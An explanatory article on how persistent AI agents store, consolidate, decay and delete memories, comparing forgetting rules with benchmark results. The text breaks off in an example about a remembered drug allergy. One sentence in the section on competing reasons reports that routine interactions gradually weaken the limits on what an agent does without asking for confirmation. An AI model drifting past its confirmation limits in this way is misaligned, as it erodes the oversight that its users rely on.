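# When and what a persistent AI agent should forget

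## What a persistent agent stores and the ways it can forget

A persistent AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that acts over many sessions and carries stored information from one to the next. Examples include a coding assistant that keeps a project's conventions on file for weeks and a customer-support agent that follows a single case through many conversations. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems by their persistence, meaning that what the agent does now depends on information it accumulated before the current prompt or task. An agent that runs only once a day can meet this definition, but an agent that clears everything between requests does not, even if it runs around the clock.

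Most persistent agents are idle most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes the usual cycle, in which an event wakes the agent, and the agent completes its task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The agent works in a session, which leaves a transcript, the raw record of messages and the agent's calls to other software.

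The saved material piles up over months. Some of it goes out of date, some was wrong to begin with, and some is material the user would rather nobody kept. "Forgetting" refers to what designers, agents and users can do about this, from lowering an item in a search ranking to destroying every copy of it.

### Why an agent needs a memory store

A language model produces its output from its weights, which are numbers set in training that ordinary use doesn't change, and its context, which is the text it is currently given. The context is lost when a session ends. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If a model seems to remember an earlier session, a program has put text about that session into the context. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes how the memory feature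 of commercial chatbots places selected summaries of earlier conversations next to the current prompt, without changing the model.

That text comes from a memory store, the files or database outside the model that hold the agent's memories. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the developer chooses where the files live and keeps them on their own infrastructure. Most forgetting is therefore ordinary file management.

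An agent can lose information before a session ends. A context holds a limited amount of text, so many systems compact a long conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* calls that summary a "lossy boundary" because the model no longer sees whatever the summary left out. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, can prompt the model to save important points to memory files before compaction, so that the summary isn't the only record of them.

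### The layers of memory

*The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts what an agent keeps into layers. Park's Korean account of the article, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists four of them.

The transcripts are at the bottom. They are bulky, and finding anything in them takes a search, but they hold the original observations, so an agent or a person can check them when a later summary looks doubtful.

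The layer above them holds notes, short texts that the agent writes for its own later use. A note might hold an observation, a rule or a plan. When the agent writes one, it is guessing that the matter will come up again.

The next layer is organised material. Anthropic's version is a wiki, a set of linked pages arranged by topic. Other systems use databases. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) lists user profiles, knowledge graphs (networks of people, things and the relations between them) and vector indexes among the forms in use. A vector index stores an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search can find passages similar in meaning to the query even if they share no words with it.

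Preloaded memory is at the top. The system places this text in the context at the start of every session without a search, so the agent doesn't need to know that there is something to look for. However, preloaded text takes up space in every session, and any error in it is loaded each time too. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the same article, says that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of one file from its automatic memory. This part serves as an index to the rest.

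*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the model's weights as agent memory, while Anthropic does not. The survey distinguishes text memory from "parametric" memory, held in the weights, and "latent" memory, held in the model's internal numerical states. This wider definition is safer for a discussion of forgetting. An agent's daily work does not alter its weights, but a developer may later train a model on the transcripts, and nobody can open the weights and delete a sentence. Latent states matter because, as Gou explains, some systems save the model's processed version of a text to avoid processing it again, which creates another copy.

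### How one remark becomes several stored objects

Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "I'm off meat until my surgery on the 14th, so find somewhere vegetarian for Friday."

The transcript now contains that sentence word for word, followed by the agent's restaurant search, the results and the booking. The agent also writes a note: "Vegetarian. Surgery on the 14th." As Gou points out, writing copies information rather than moving it, so the original sentence stays in the transcript. The note is already less accurate than that sentence, because the user described a temporary arrangement and the note records a permanent trait.

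A few nights later, a maintenance program reorganizes the notes. It puts the diet on one page and the surgery on another, and the search index gains an embedding for each. The program also adds the word "vegetarian" to preloaded memory, because a person's diet is relevant to any request about food. The pages, the embeddings and the preloaded word are all derived memories, meaning that the agent produced them from earlier material.

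Older wordings of the note may also survive. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that every change to a memory on the company's hosted agent service creates a new version that nobody can edit, so a developer who corrects the note can still recover the uncorrected text. The restaurant also has a booking, which is outside the memory store. Ding and colleagues call such things external commitments and argue that each should stay traceable to the stored information that led to it. If the developer trains a future model on this transcript, the remark may also affect that model's weights.

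If the user now asks the assistant to forget the surgery, the request covers a line in a transcript, a note, a page, an embedding that doesn't contain the word "surgery", and perhaps an old version of the note. Finding them all requires the lineage, a record of which memories came from which earlier ones. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that provides part of this record by showing which agent and session a memory came from.

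### The operations

Whether a forgetting operation can be reversed is a separate question from whether the information still exists. An operation can be irreversible and still leave all the information in place, as archiving a memory store does in Anthropic's hosted service. i-SCOOP reports that an archived store becomes read-only and unavailable to new sessions, and that developers cannot unarchive it.

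| Operation | What happens | Can someone reverse it? | What becomes of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to write | The agent makes no note of something | Yes, while the transcript lasts | Harder to reach: only the transcript has it |
| Expiry | The system removes a memory after a set time | Only if the removal left a copy | Gone or harder to reach, depending on the kind of removal |
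| Decay | A memory's weight in retrieval falls as time passes without use | Yes, by raising the weight again | Harder to reach, but complete |
| Supersession | The system marks a memory as replaced by a newer one | Yes, if it kept the old text | Harder to reach if kept; otherwise gone from the store |
| Consolidation | The agent or another program merges, corrects and shortens notes | Only from transcripts or saved versions | The gist stays; dropped details are gone from the notes |
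| Logical deletion | A record leaves the user's view or its table | Yes, for anyone who holds a surviving copy | Harder to reach |
| Purge | The operator destroys a memory, its copies and the memories derived from it | No | Gone |
| Unlearning | The developer changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training | Only by going back to saved earlier weights | Gone from the model's behaviour if it works; stored text is unaffected |

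An expiry rule sets when a memory is forgotten, but not how thoroughly. In the example, the note about the diet could expire on the 14th because the user supplied that date, but the designer would still have to choose whether expiry hides the note or destroys it.

Decay suits material that nobody has marked with an end date. Gou cites MemoryBank, a research system from 2023 that ranks memories lower over time, following a forgetting curve from the psychology of human memory. Under such a scheme, the surgery note drops in rank if nothing retrieves it for months. A specific enough question may still retrieve it, so decay does little for a user who wants the fact gone.

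Supersession applies when the user later writes, "I'm eating meat again." A system could overwrite the old note, or it could keep both and record when each was true, as Zep does. Gou describes Zep as a knowledge graph that attaches a validity interval to each fact. If the system keeps both, the old fact stays in the store, and the agent can use it to explain why it booked a vegetarian restaurant in the spring.

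Consolidation usually loses information by accident. Its purpose is to improve memory, and Anthropic, which runs it between sessions, calls it dreaming. But a shorter text has to leave something out, and Gou says that details and conditions are usually what is lost. "Until the 14th" is one such condition. Ding and colleagues add that a summary can lose the one date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall, which makes this kind of loss easy to miss.

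Much of what products and papers call forgetting or deletion is logical deletion at most. Gou defines forgetting to include both removing a memory and merely giving it less weight. Ding and colleagues head their discussion of the subject "deletion as a retrieval edit, not an erasure". A purge requires much more. i-SCOOP reports that when a developer permanently deletes a memory store on Anthropic's service, all the memories and versions in it are deleted too. But the session log is a separate record, so the user's original sentence about surgery is purged only once somebody has dealt with the log and any copies elsewhere.

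### Reasons that pull against each other

There are often reasons both to keep and to delete the same memory. Keeping it can spare the agent repeated work, but a store that only grows can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a study in which, once the facts had changed, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Users do not want to explain a solved problem twice, but they may trust the assistant less when a remark about surgery resurfaces in a conversation about lunch, or when they learn, as Dobson warns, that remembered conversations add up to a profile a company can make money from. A person may make an erasure request, a legal demand that an organisation delete data about them, while other rules oblige the organisation to keep certain records. Stored notes can also cause memory-induced drift, a change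 in the agent's judgment or conduct in cases where what it has stored should make no difference. Ding and colleagues cite work in which routine interactions gradually weaken the limits on what an agent does without asking for confirmation. Deleting everything does not solve the problem, because it can also remove the correction that was keeping the agent behaving correctly, or the transcript that would have exposed a bad note.

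### Where the research has gone

Researchers have studied how agents store and retrieve memories much more than how they forget them. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, all but fourteen of them from 2023 to 2026, and labelled each with the stage or stages of memory management that it mainly deals with. They labelled 269 works with retrieval, 200 with writing and 66 with forgetting. Another label, auditing, applied to 88 works and means accounting for how an agent used its stored information. Only 27 works offered any form of rollback, the ability to undo decisions that a bad memory had influenced.

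Most of the search rounds targeted topics expected to have little work, including deletion and rollback. The extra rounds made the collection more than four times as large, but the share of works on governing memory rose only from about a sixth to about a third. Because the search favored these topics, the counts probably understate the imbalance, if anything. The counts are still rough. The paper describes its collection as a scoped map, not a census, and the labels come from a single pass. A second coder checked 236 of the works blind, with agreement of 0.82 on the stages.

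The gap has also been narrowing. The share of works dealing with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, a year the survey covers only in part. The share dealing with rollback stayed below 10% throughout, and no work in the collection reports how often an agent recovers after its memory becomes faulty, or what resources recovery takes.

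## Deciding what to write down

The easiest way for an agent to forget something is never to write it down. Without a note, there is no expiry date to set, no risk of contradicting a newer note, and no summaries or embeddings to find and delete later. The original words remain only in the transcript.

Every note an agent writes is a prediction, because the agent must, as Anthropic writes of Claude, "decide what's worth remembering before it knows what's next". 机器之心 separates two kinds of prediction. An agent that writes down a rule predicts that the same pattern will come up again, while one that writes down a checked fact predicts that a later session will use it without checking it again. The second prediction is riskier because the fact also has to stay true in the meantime.

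### Two sets of notes on the same game

Anthropic had several Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which the player explores a map and earns badges by beating a series of opponents. Each model had a folder of memory files that it could read and write. 机器之心 describes the folders of two models after about 10,000 steps.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, wrote down nearly everything, with a separate file for every battle, item it picked up and character it met. It had 413 files in 225 folders and had earned one badge. Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, had nine files in two folders plus a top-level file named global.md, and had earned four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the total size of the files at about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

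Fable 5 mostly recorded what the game would not show it. The player's money and position are available on every turn, so it left them out. Its top-level file held the current goal, plans for upcoming badge fights and its own rules for using the memory. One folder held routes, and the other held what it had worked out about the game's mechanics. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it wrote that after three or more failures it should change the timing of its button presses, and added that this had worked immediately. (Catching is partly random in this game, so one success is thin support for that rule. A short memory can still contain superstitions.)

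Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000 it began building its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

The badge comparison confounds memory habits with general ability. Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further even with Sonnet 3.7's folder. It may also have needed fewer notes because it already knew the game. *The Brave Wanderer*, a player's account of running Fable 5 on *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, reports that the model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game had shown it. An earlier Anthropic comparison has the same weakness. *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* recounts that Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files after 14,000 steps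 and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges.

Swapping the folders between models, or having one model play under two different note-taking rules, would separate the two causes. Until someone runs such a test, the 17 idle steps are better evidence than the badges, because they show that upkeep took steps away from play within a single run.

### The same model with and without memory

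A database task in CL-Bench avoids part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark to measure whether agents improve with experience. In this task, the agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are deliberately obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works can therefore score higher than one that has to explore it again.

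In Anthropic's version, each question started a new session, and only a memory directory carried over. After answering, the model received the correct answer and could write a note. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* gives the average rewards:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
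| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |

For an agent that answered everything correctly, a rise like Opus 5.5's would mean going from about five queries per question to two or three. Opus 5 gained the most, but it also had the most room to improve. Asawa and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each model's gain by its room for improvement. If the highest possible reward is 1, both 5.5 models made a little over half of their possible gain, and Opus 5 made about 60%. So a stronger model does not always get more from its notes, although one did in another game, the deck-builder *Slay the Spire*. monkfrom.earth's *claude fable 5 hidden details* quotes Anthropic's finding that file-based memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8 in that game.

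The notes differed in how far the models had tested them. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 kept one reference document and began marking which facts it had confirmed. Opus 5 was the first to develop a failure into a tested rule, and most of its entries included both the rule and how the model knew it was right.

### Telling the agent what to keep

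Anthropic also gave the models specific rules about what to write, one at a time. When told to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory. This is probably because a list of failures helps the agent avoid some wrong queries but doesn't contain the right one, which the agent needs to save its budget in this task.

Sonnet 4.6 needed more direction than Sonnet 5. It read its memory directory first in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. Anthropic therefore told Sonnet 4.6 to read the files before answering and then test its explanations of past errors. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only light guidance, which is to write a note when someone asks for one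 or when something is clearly worth keeping.

Light guidance worked poorly in another study. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) discusses Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which small grid puzzles return later with new inputs and feedback uses up part of a fixed budget. Three agent programs, all running GPT-6 Luna, chose for themselves what to save, and their notes made almost no difference to how much of the budget they used. One of them loaded its saved files almost every time a puzzle returned, but the files held only general advice. When instructed to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, the same agents achieved between 0.17 and 0.62 of the budget reduction possible through learning.

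These results are compatible because "record only failures" excluded the most useful material, whereas "keep a runnable program" specified it. A designer who knows what a returning task will need should tell the agent to save it. Otherwise, the designer should explain what the memory is for rather than ban whole categories of material.

### How one stored mistake becomes several

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) held the model fixed and varied only what went into memory. They tested three agents: one wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

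Each agent stored its past tasks and outputs, and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for each new task. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the stored output was right, but the agent also tends to repeat stored mistakes. If it saves the new result as well, it has two bad examples to use on the next similar task.

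The study compared four policies. The first kept a fixed set of correct examples. The second saved everything. The third let a language model judge which results to save. The fourth saved only results close enough to the known right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

| Policy | Medical records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 16.9% (100 records) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
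| Save everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model as judge | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Check against the right answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

The medical and driving agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new. A further test with the driving agent supports the explanation that errors spread. Xiong and colleagues replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones but left the choice of examples alone. When the agent had saved everything, its performance fell further behind this corrected version as the run went on, whereas with the strict check the gap closed.

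They then tested deletion. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved over a set period. Combined with the strict check, it shrank the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy at 39.0%. Another rule looked at results: once the agent had used a record several times, the rule deleted it if the tasks it had served as an example for had gone badly on average. This raised accuracy to 42.7% on medical records and 67.7% on network attacks. Using both rules gave 42.9% on medical records with only 248 records. (The paper's formula for the combined rule would delete only records that fail both tests. Its memories are smaller than either rule produces alone, so the experiments evidently deleted records that failed either one.)

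The results depended on the judge. When a language model did the judging, the results-based rule cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes threw out good examples. The strict check used the right answers, which a working agent usually doesn't have, so its scores are better read as an upper limit than as what a designer should expect. Newer models may also copy their examples less closely, though the researchers saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

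### Tests to apply before writing

*Can the agent look it up again?* If it can do so easily, a note adds little and may go stale while the source stays current. Lorica advises storing what is hard to rediscover, such as verified fixes. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports no benefit on software tasks from letting agents search their old transcripts when they had other sources of context. The post gives no figures, but theahura had built a product on the opposite belief. The CL-Bench agent could always explore the database again, but its notes were still useful because exploring took a lot of effort. A table name that takes four queries to find is worth writing down, but a customer's current balance isn't, because it can change.

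*Has anything checked it?* The agent's own confidence is a poor check, as the results with a model as judge suggest. A query that ran, a test that passed or a correction from the user is better. The note should include what the check was and when it happened, because even checked facts go out of date. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes an unannounced change after question 20 in the full version of the CL-Bench task, which renames tables and splits columns, making previously correct notes misleading. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early wrong beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

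People disagree about what counts as sensitive. *Claude's memory is getting less awkward, which is the real story* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive topics, points out that some users would hate an assistant to remember their health or politics, while others would find it much less useful if it forgot. Asking the user is therefore a sensible default, and legal limits on collecting such data may also apply. Often the agent can also store the consequence without the reason. For the user who gave up meat before surgery, "no meat until the 14th" is enough to book a restaurant, and it keeps the operation out of the wiki pages and the search index.

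*Is it about someone else?* Suppose a user asks for help writing to a sister who is getting divorced. The user can agree to notes about themselves, but the sister doesn't know the memory store exists and can't correct notes about her. The agent should finish the message and save nothing about her, unless its job is to keep track of other people, as when it manages a contact list.

### The case against strict filters

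A person or a later review can find a bad note that was saved, but nobody sees when a strict filter keeps out a useful one, because it leaves no trace and the agent works the problem out again. Lorica suggests comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks. If the two perform about the same on recurring tasks, the filter may be too strict, or the agent may be failing to retrieve the notes it has. In one system Lorica describes, the right rule was in the store on 154 occasions but reached the agent on only 40 of them.

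There is also evidence for keeping everything, at least over a short run. When Asawa and colleagues compared memory systems across the six CL-Bench tasks, the best result came from Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context. It captured 25.4% of the available room for improvement, compared with 18.2% for the same model with a notepad it maintained itself. An agent that works for months can't keep its whole history in the context, so it has to select at some point, but it can delay the choice as long as the transcripts still exist.

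A rule that allows only checked facts into memory would also exclude things the agent can't yet check, such as a hunch about why a test keeps failing. Labelling the hunch as unconfirmed, as Opus 4.7 did, takes a few words and lets the agent test it in a later session.

So the tests shouldn't all be equally strict. An agent can apply a looser test to notes whose only risk is being useless, because the deletion results show that a system with a reliable measure of success can remove poor records after seeing them in use. It should decide whether to keep sensitive material and facts about other people before writing them down, because deleting a note later won't remove the copies already made from it.

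## Setting how long each memory lasts

Ding and colleagues found that research on forgetting relies more on decay than on deletion. Designers usually justify decay by comparing it to human forgetting, which follows a well-known curve.

### How people forget

The curve comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who tested his own memory in 1879 and 1880. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again. He measured savings, the share of the original learning effort he no longer needed when relearning. If a list takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, the savings are 20%. His savings were 58% after about 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days.

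Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* and got similar results. Dros was the only subject and spent 70 hours on it. The curve is therefore based on a handful of people memorizing material chosen because it had no meaning, which makes it an odd model for a user's notes.

Agent designers also often get the shape of the forgetting curve wrong. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe human forgetting as exponential, and *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) calls Ebbinghaus's curve "close to exponential". An exponential curve falls by the same fraction over equal periods. One that passed through Ebbinghaus's first two results would halve about every two hours and leave almost nothing after a day, when relearning still took him a third less time than the original learning.

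A power function fits forgetting better than an exponential one, because the fraction lost per day shrinks as the memory ages. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the function as p(t) = μ(1 + t)^−a, where μ is the memory's initial strength, t is the time since learning and a sets the speed of forgetting. Ebbinghaus fitted a power function in 1880 and a logarithmic one in 1885. Murre and Dros write that the curve probably jumps upward at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

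The choice of curve matters most for old memories. Under a power law with t in days and a = 0.5, a two-year-old memory keeps about a third of the strength it had at 90 days. Under an exponential curve with a 30-day time scale, it keeps less than a billionth.

Time may not be the main cause of forgetting. According to the interference account, people fail to recall something because similar memories compete with it. Benton Underwood pointed out in 1957 that people forget a list much faster if they have already learned many others.

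Interference applies to machines better than decay does. A two-year-old file is the same as when the agent saved it, but a search may return twenty similar notes ahead of it. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding up each memory's similarity to the others and removing memories that have a high total and little value. Under that rule, an old note can stay if no others closely resemble it, because it doesn't make other notes harder to find.

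### The odds of needing something again

John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued in 1991 that forgetting is adaptive. They counted how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and in adults' speech to children, and how often the same people sent Anderson e-mail. The longer an item had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and the odds fell roughly as a power function. Items that had appeared often were more likely to return. Human recall follows the same patterns, so they concluded that people most easily remember what they will probably need.

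The argument includes an economic rule that an item should stay available while p × G > C. Here p is the probability of needing the item, G is the value of having it when needed, and C is the cost of keeping it available.

For a machine, the storage part of C is tiny. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) puts one embedding at about 3 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them take up 300 megabytes, which costs about a cent a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. If C included only storage, a designer following the rule would keep nearly everything.

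The larger harms come when a retrieved note takes up context and distracts or misleads the model, or when a stored note leaks. So the designer applies the same rule to two decisions: whether to keep the note at all, where C is mostly the risk of exposure, and whether to show it to the model in a given session, where C is mostly crowding. A note may well be worth keeping even when it isn't worth showing in the current session.

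A designer could estimate p from the agent's own logs by checking how often notes of each type prove useful 10, 100 or 300 days after their last use. But the logs only record uses of notes that the search returned. Once decay pushes a note too far down the ranking to be returned, the logs record no more uses of it, and its estimated p falls further. Running some searches without the decay would show whether low-ranked notes were still useful.

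### Expiry dates, full stores and importance scores

The simplest method is a fixed expiry time, which works well when the fact has a known end, like the diet that lasts until surgery on the 14th. Using the same expiry time for every memory works badly. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Caching for the Future* that a user's profession may stay the same for years, while the room for this morning's meeting is out of date by the afternoon.

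Another method deletes items only when the store is full. First-in, first-out removal (FIFO) deletes the oldest item, and least-recently-used removal (LRU) deletes the item that has gone longest without use. Under either rule, how long an unused note lasts depends on how fast the agent adds new ones, whatever the note contains. If a store holds 500 notes and the agent adds five a day, LRU deletes an unused note within about 100 days. If the agent adds fifty a day, LRU deletes it within about ten.

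Alqithami argues in *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) that LRU is close to optimal when a note's usefulness falls exponentially with time since its last use. The notes also have to be about equally valuable, because LRU ignores their value.

Wei and colleagues' system, FadeMem, scores a note's importance by adding up its relevance to the recent conversation, how often the agent has used it and how recent it is. High-scoring notes go into a layer that decays slowly, and low-scoring ones into a layer that decays fast. Each use strengthens a note, though repeated uses add less. The system deletes a note when its strength falls below a threshold or when it has gone unused for too long.

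Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, score the nodes of a knowledge graph, which stand for things such as people, events and preferences. The score gives a weight of 0.35 to time since last use, 0.25 to number of uses, 0.20 to number of connections and 0.20 to the number of conversational turns since the node was created. The system deletes nodes that score below 0.10, along with their connections. The researchers chose the weights in advance and didn't tune them.

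### Choosing the shape of the decay

A Weibull function lets a designer set the speed and the shape of decay separately:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

The weight w starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the time t grows. The scale η sets how long this takes, and the shape κ sets whether the loss comes early or late. With η = 30 days, the weights are:

| Shape | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | After two years |
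|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| κ = 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.05 | Under one in a billion |
| κ = 2 | 0.89 | 0.37 | About 0.0001 | Effectively 0 |

At κ = 1, the decay is exponential. At κ = 2, a note keeps most of its weight for a couple of weeks and then loses it quickly, which suits the working details of a month-long project. At κ = 0.5, a note loses weight quickly at first and slowly afterwards, which is closer to the human forgetting curve.

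A low κ also suits a store that mixes notes useful for days with notes useful for years. Most of the short-lived notes drop out early, and a note that is still useful after a year is likely to stay useful. A separate curve for each kind of note is better still, if the designer can tell the kinds apart.

FadeMem's decay is a Weibull function in different notation, with κ = 0.8 in the slow layer and 1.2 in the fast one. For a note with zero importance, Wei and colleagues give half-lives of 11.25 days in the slow layer and 5.02 days in the fast one. Such a note wouldn't stay in the slow layer, so real half-lives there are longer. Wei and colleagues report that important memories decay three to five times more slowly than the baseline, but even five times 11.25 days is less than two months.

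The designer must also decide what date to measure a memory's age from. *LiCoMemory* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measures t from the date of the stored fact. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts LiCoMemory's function but measures t from the last successful retrieval. A fact from two years ago that the agent successfully retrieved yesterday is therefore old under the first scheme and fresh under the second.

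### Tests of forgetting rules

Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on simulated interactions between users and an agent over 30 days. They compared it with a 16,000-token window that drops the oldest text, and with three existing memory systems. "Critical facts" included users' preferences and constraints.

| System | Critical facts retained | Contextual information retained | Storage used |
|---|---|---|---|
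| 16,000-token window | 50.2% | 44.8% | 100% |
| LangChain Memory | 71.2% | 65.3% | 100% |
| MemGPT | 75.6% | 62.8% | 85.3% |
| Mem0 | 78.4% | 69.1% | 100% |
| FadeMem | 82.1% | 71.0% | 55.0% |

FadeMem retained the most with the least storage, though it lost nearly 18% of the critical facts in a month. It's hard to tell how much of its advantage came from decay, because FadeMem also merges related notes and resolves contradictions.

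The researchers removed some of these parts in a second test, on a set of long conversations called LoCoMo. On questions that require several facts, the full FadeMem system scored 29.43 and Mem0 scored 28.37. Without merging, FadeMem scored 13.63, less than half of Mem0's score, even though its notes still decayed. Without the split into slow and fast layers, it scored 19.45, so varying the decay rate seems to help. The researchers did not report results with only decay switched off.

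Alqithami's benchmark, FiFA, compares forgetting rules directly. Fifteen simulated agents took part in social, project, learning, crisis and reflection scenarios, with memory limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The design had six rules, five limits and ten repetitions, or 300 runs. Priority Decay removes the notes with the least estimated usefulness per token. Hybrid combines removal by age, summarising and removal by importance. The results table covers five of the six rules:

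| Rule | Overall | Coherence | Goals completed | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Drop | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| FIFO | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Priority Decay | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| LRU | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.768 | 0.730 |

Random Drop, which deletes notes at random, ranked first. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which names Hybrid as the best rule with an overall score of about 0.911. Alqithami attributes the result partly to the scoring. It rewards rules that use few resources, and it gives nearly every rule full marks for social recall (a fifth of the total) because an agent that rarely mentions social facts rarely gets one wrong. But changing the weights for resource use and goals wouldn't put Hybrid ahead, because Random Drop beat it on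 every measure except privacy, where the differences between rules were not statistically significant.

I wouldn't conclude from this that random deletion is a good policy. Agents completed only 6 to 8% of their goals whichever rule they used, and giving them sixteen times as much memory made no significant difference, so the scenarios probably didn't depend much on which old notes survived. Lam and colleagues nevertheless cite FiFA as evidence that rules like Priority Decay cut costs without sacrificing functionality.

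Rusu and colleagues' test covers a longer period. They used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about conversations dated over roughly 33 months, and put all the conversations into one graph of 27,021 nodes. One round of pruning removed 9.8% of the nodes and shrank the file from 440.6 to 398.6 megabytes. Word overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.293. A language model judged 30.0% of the answers correct before pruning and 28.4% after. The 95% interval for that change was −3.8 to +0.6 percentage points.

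The loss is small, but random pruning might have done as well. If each correct answer depended on a single node, removing 9.8% of nodes at random would lower the score by about three points, which is within that interval. Rusu and colleagues did not have the budget to test random pruning and list it as their first priority for further work. Given FiFA's result, any test of a forgetting rule should include this comparison.

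Bhandari and colleagues compared decay with the simpler alternative of telling the model how old each memory is. Their test had 1,320 questions about memories that go out of date at different speeds. Adding one recency rule for all memories raised the accuracy of a plain search from 37.0% to 37.5%. In their own system, setting decay rates by memory type raised accuracy from 35.8% to 37.1%.

These systems returned the top search result as the answer. A language model that read ten results and wrote an answer scored 62.7%. Its score rose to 67.2% when it also had each memory's age and guidance on how quickly each type of memory goes stale. Printing a date next to a note is easy, so it's sensible to try that before tuning a decay formula.

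(The paper's main claim for type-based decay is a "generalization gap" of +0.108, which Bhandari and colleagues interpret as good accuracy at a time gap the system wasn't set up for. Under their own formula, a positive number means that accuracy dipped there, so either the formula or the interpretation has the wrong sign.)

### A fact needed once in two years

Suppose a user mentions in passing that penicillin makes her throat swell. The subject doesn't come up again for two years. Then she gets a tooth infection and asks the assistant to fill in a new clinic's form, which includes a question about drug allergies. If the assistant no longer has that note, it may write "none known", and she may sign the form without noticing. The clinic should ask her again in person, but the form is meant to catch allergies like hers.

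Recency-based rules delete the note long before then. The 500-note LRU store removes it within about 100 days. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* uses a half-life of about 29 days for memories awaiting consolidation, which would reduce the note's score to a forty-millionth of its original value. In Rusu and colleagues' graph, the score falls below 0.10 after about 163 days if the other three signals contribute nothing.

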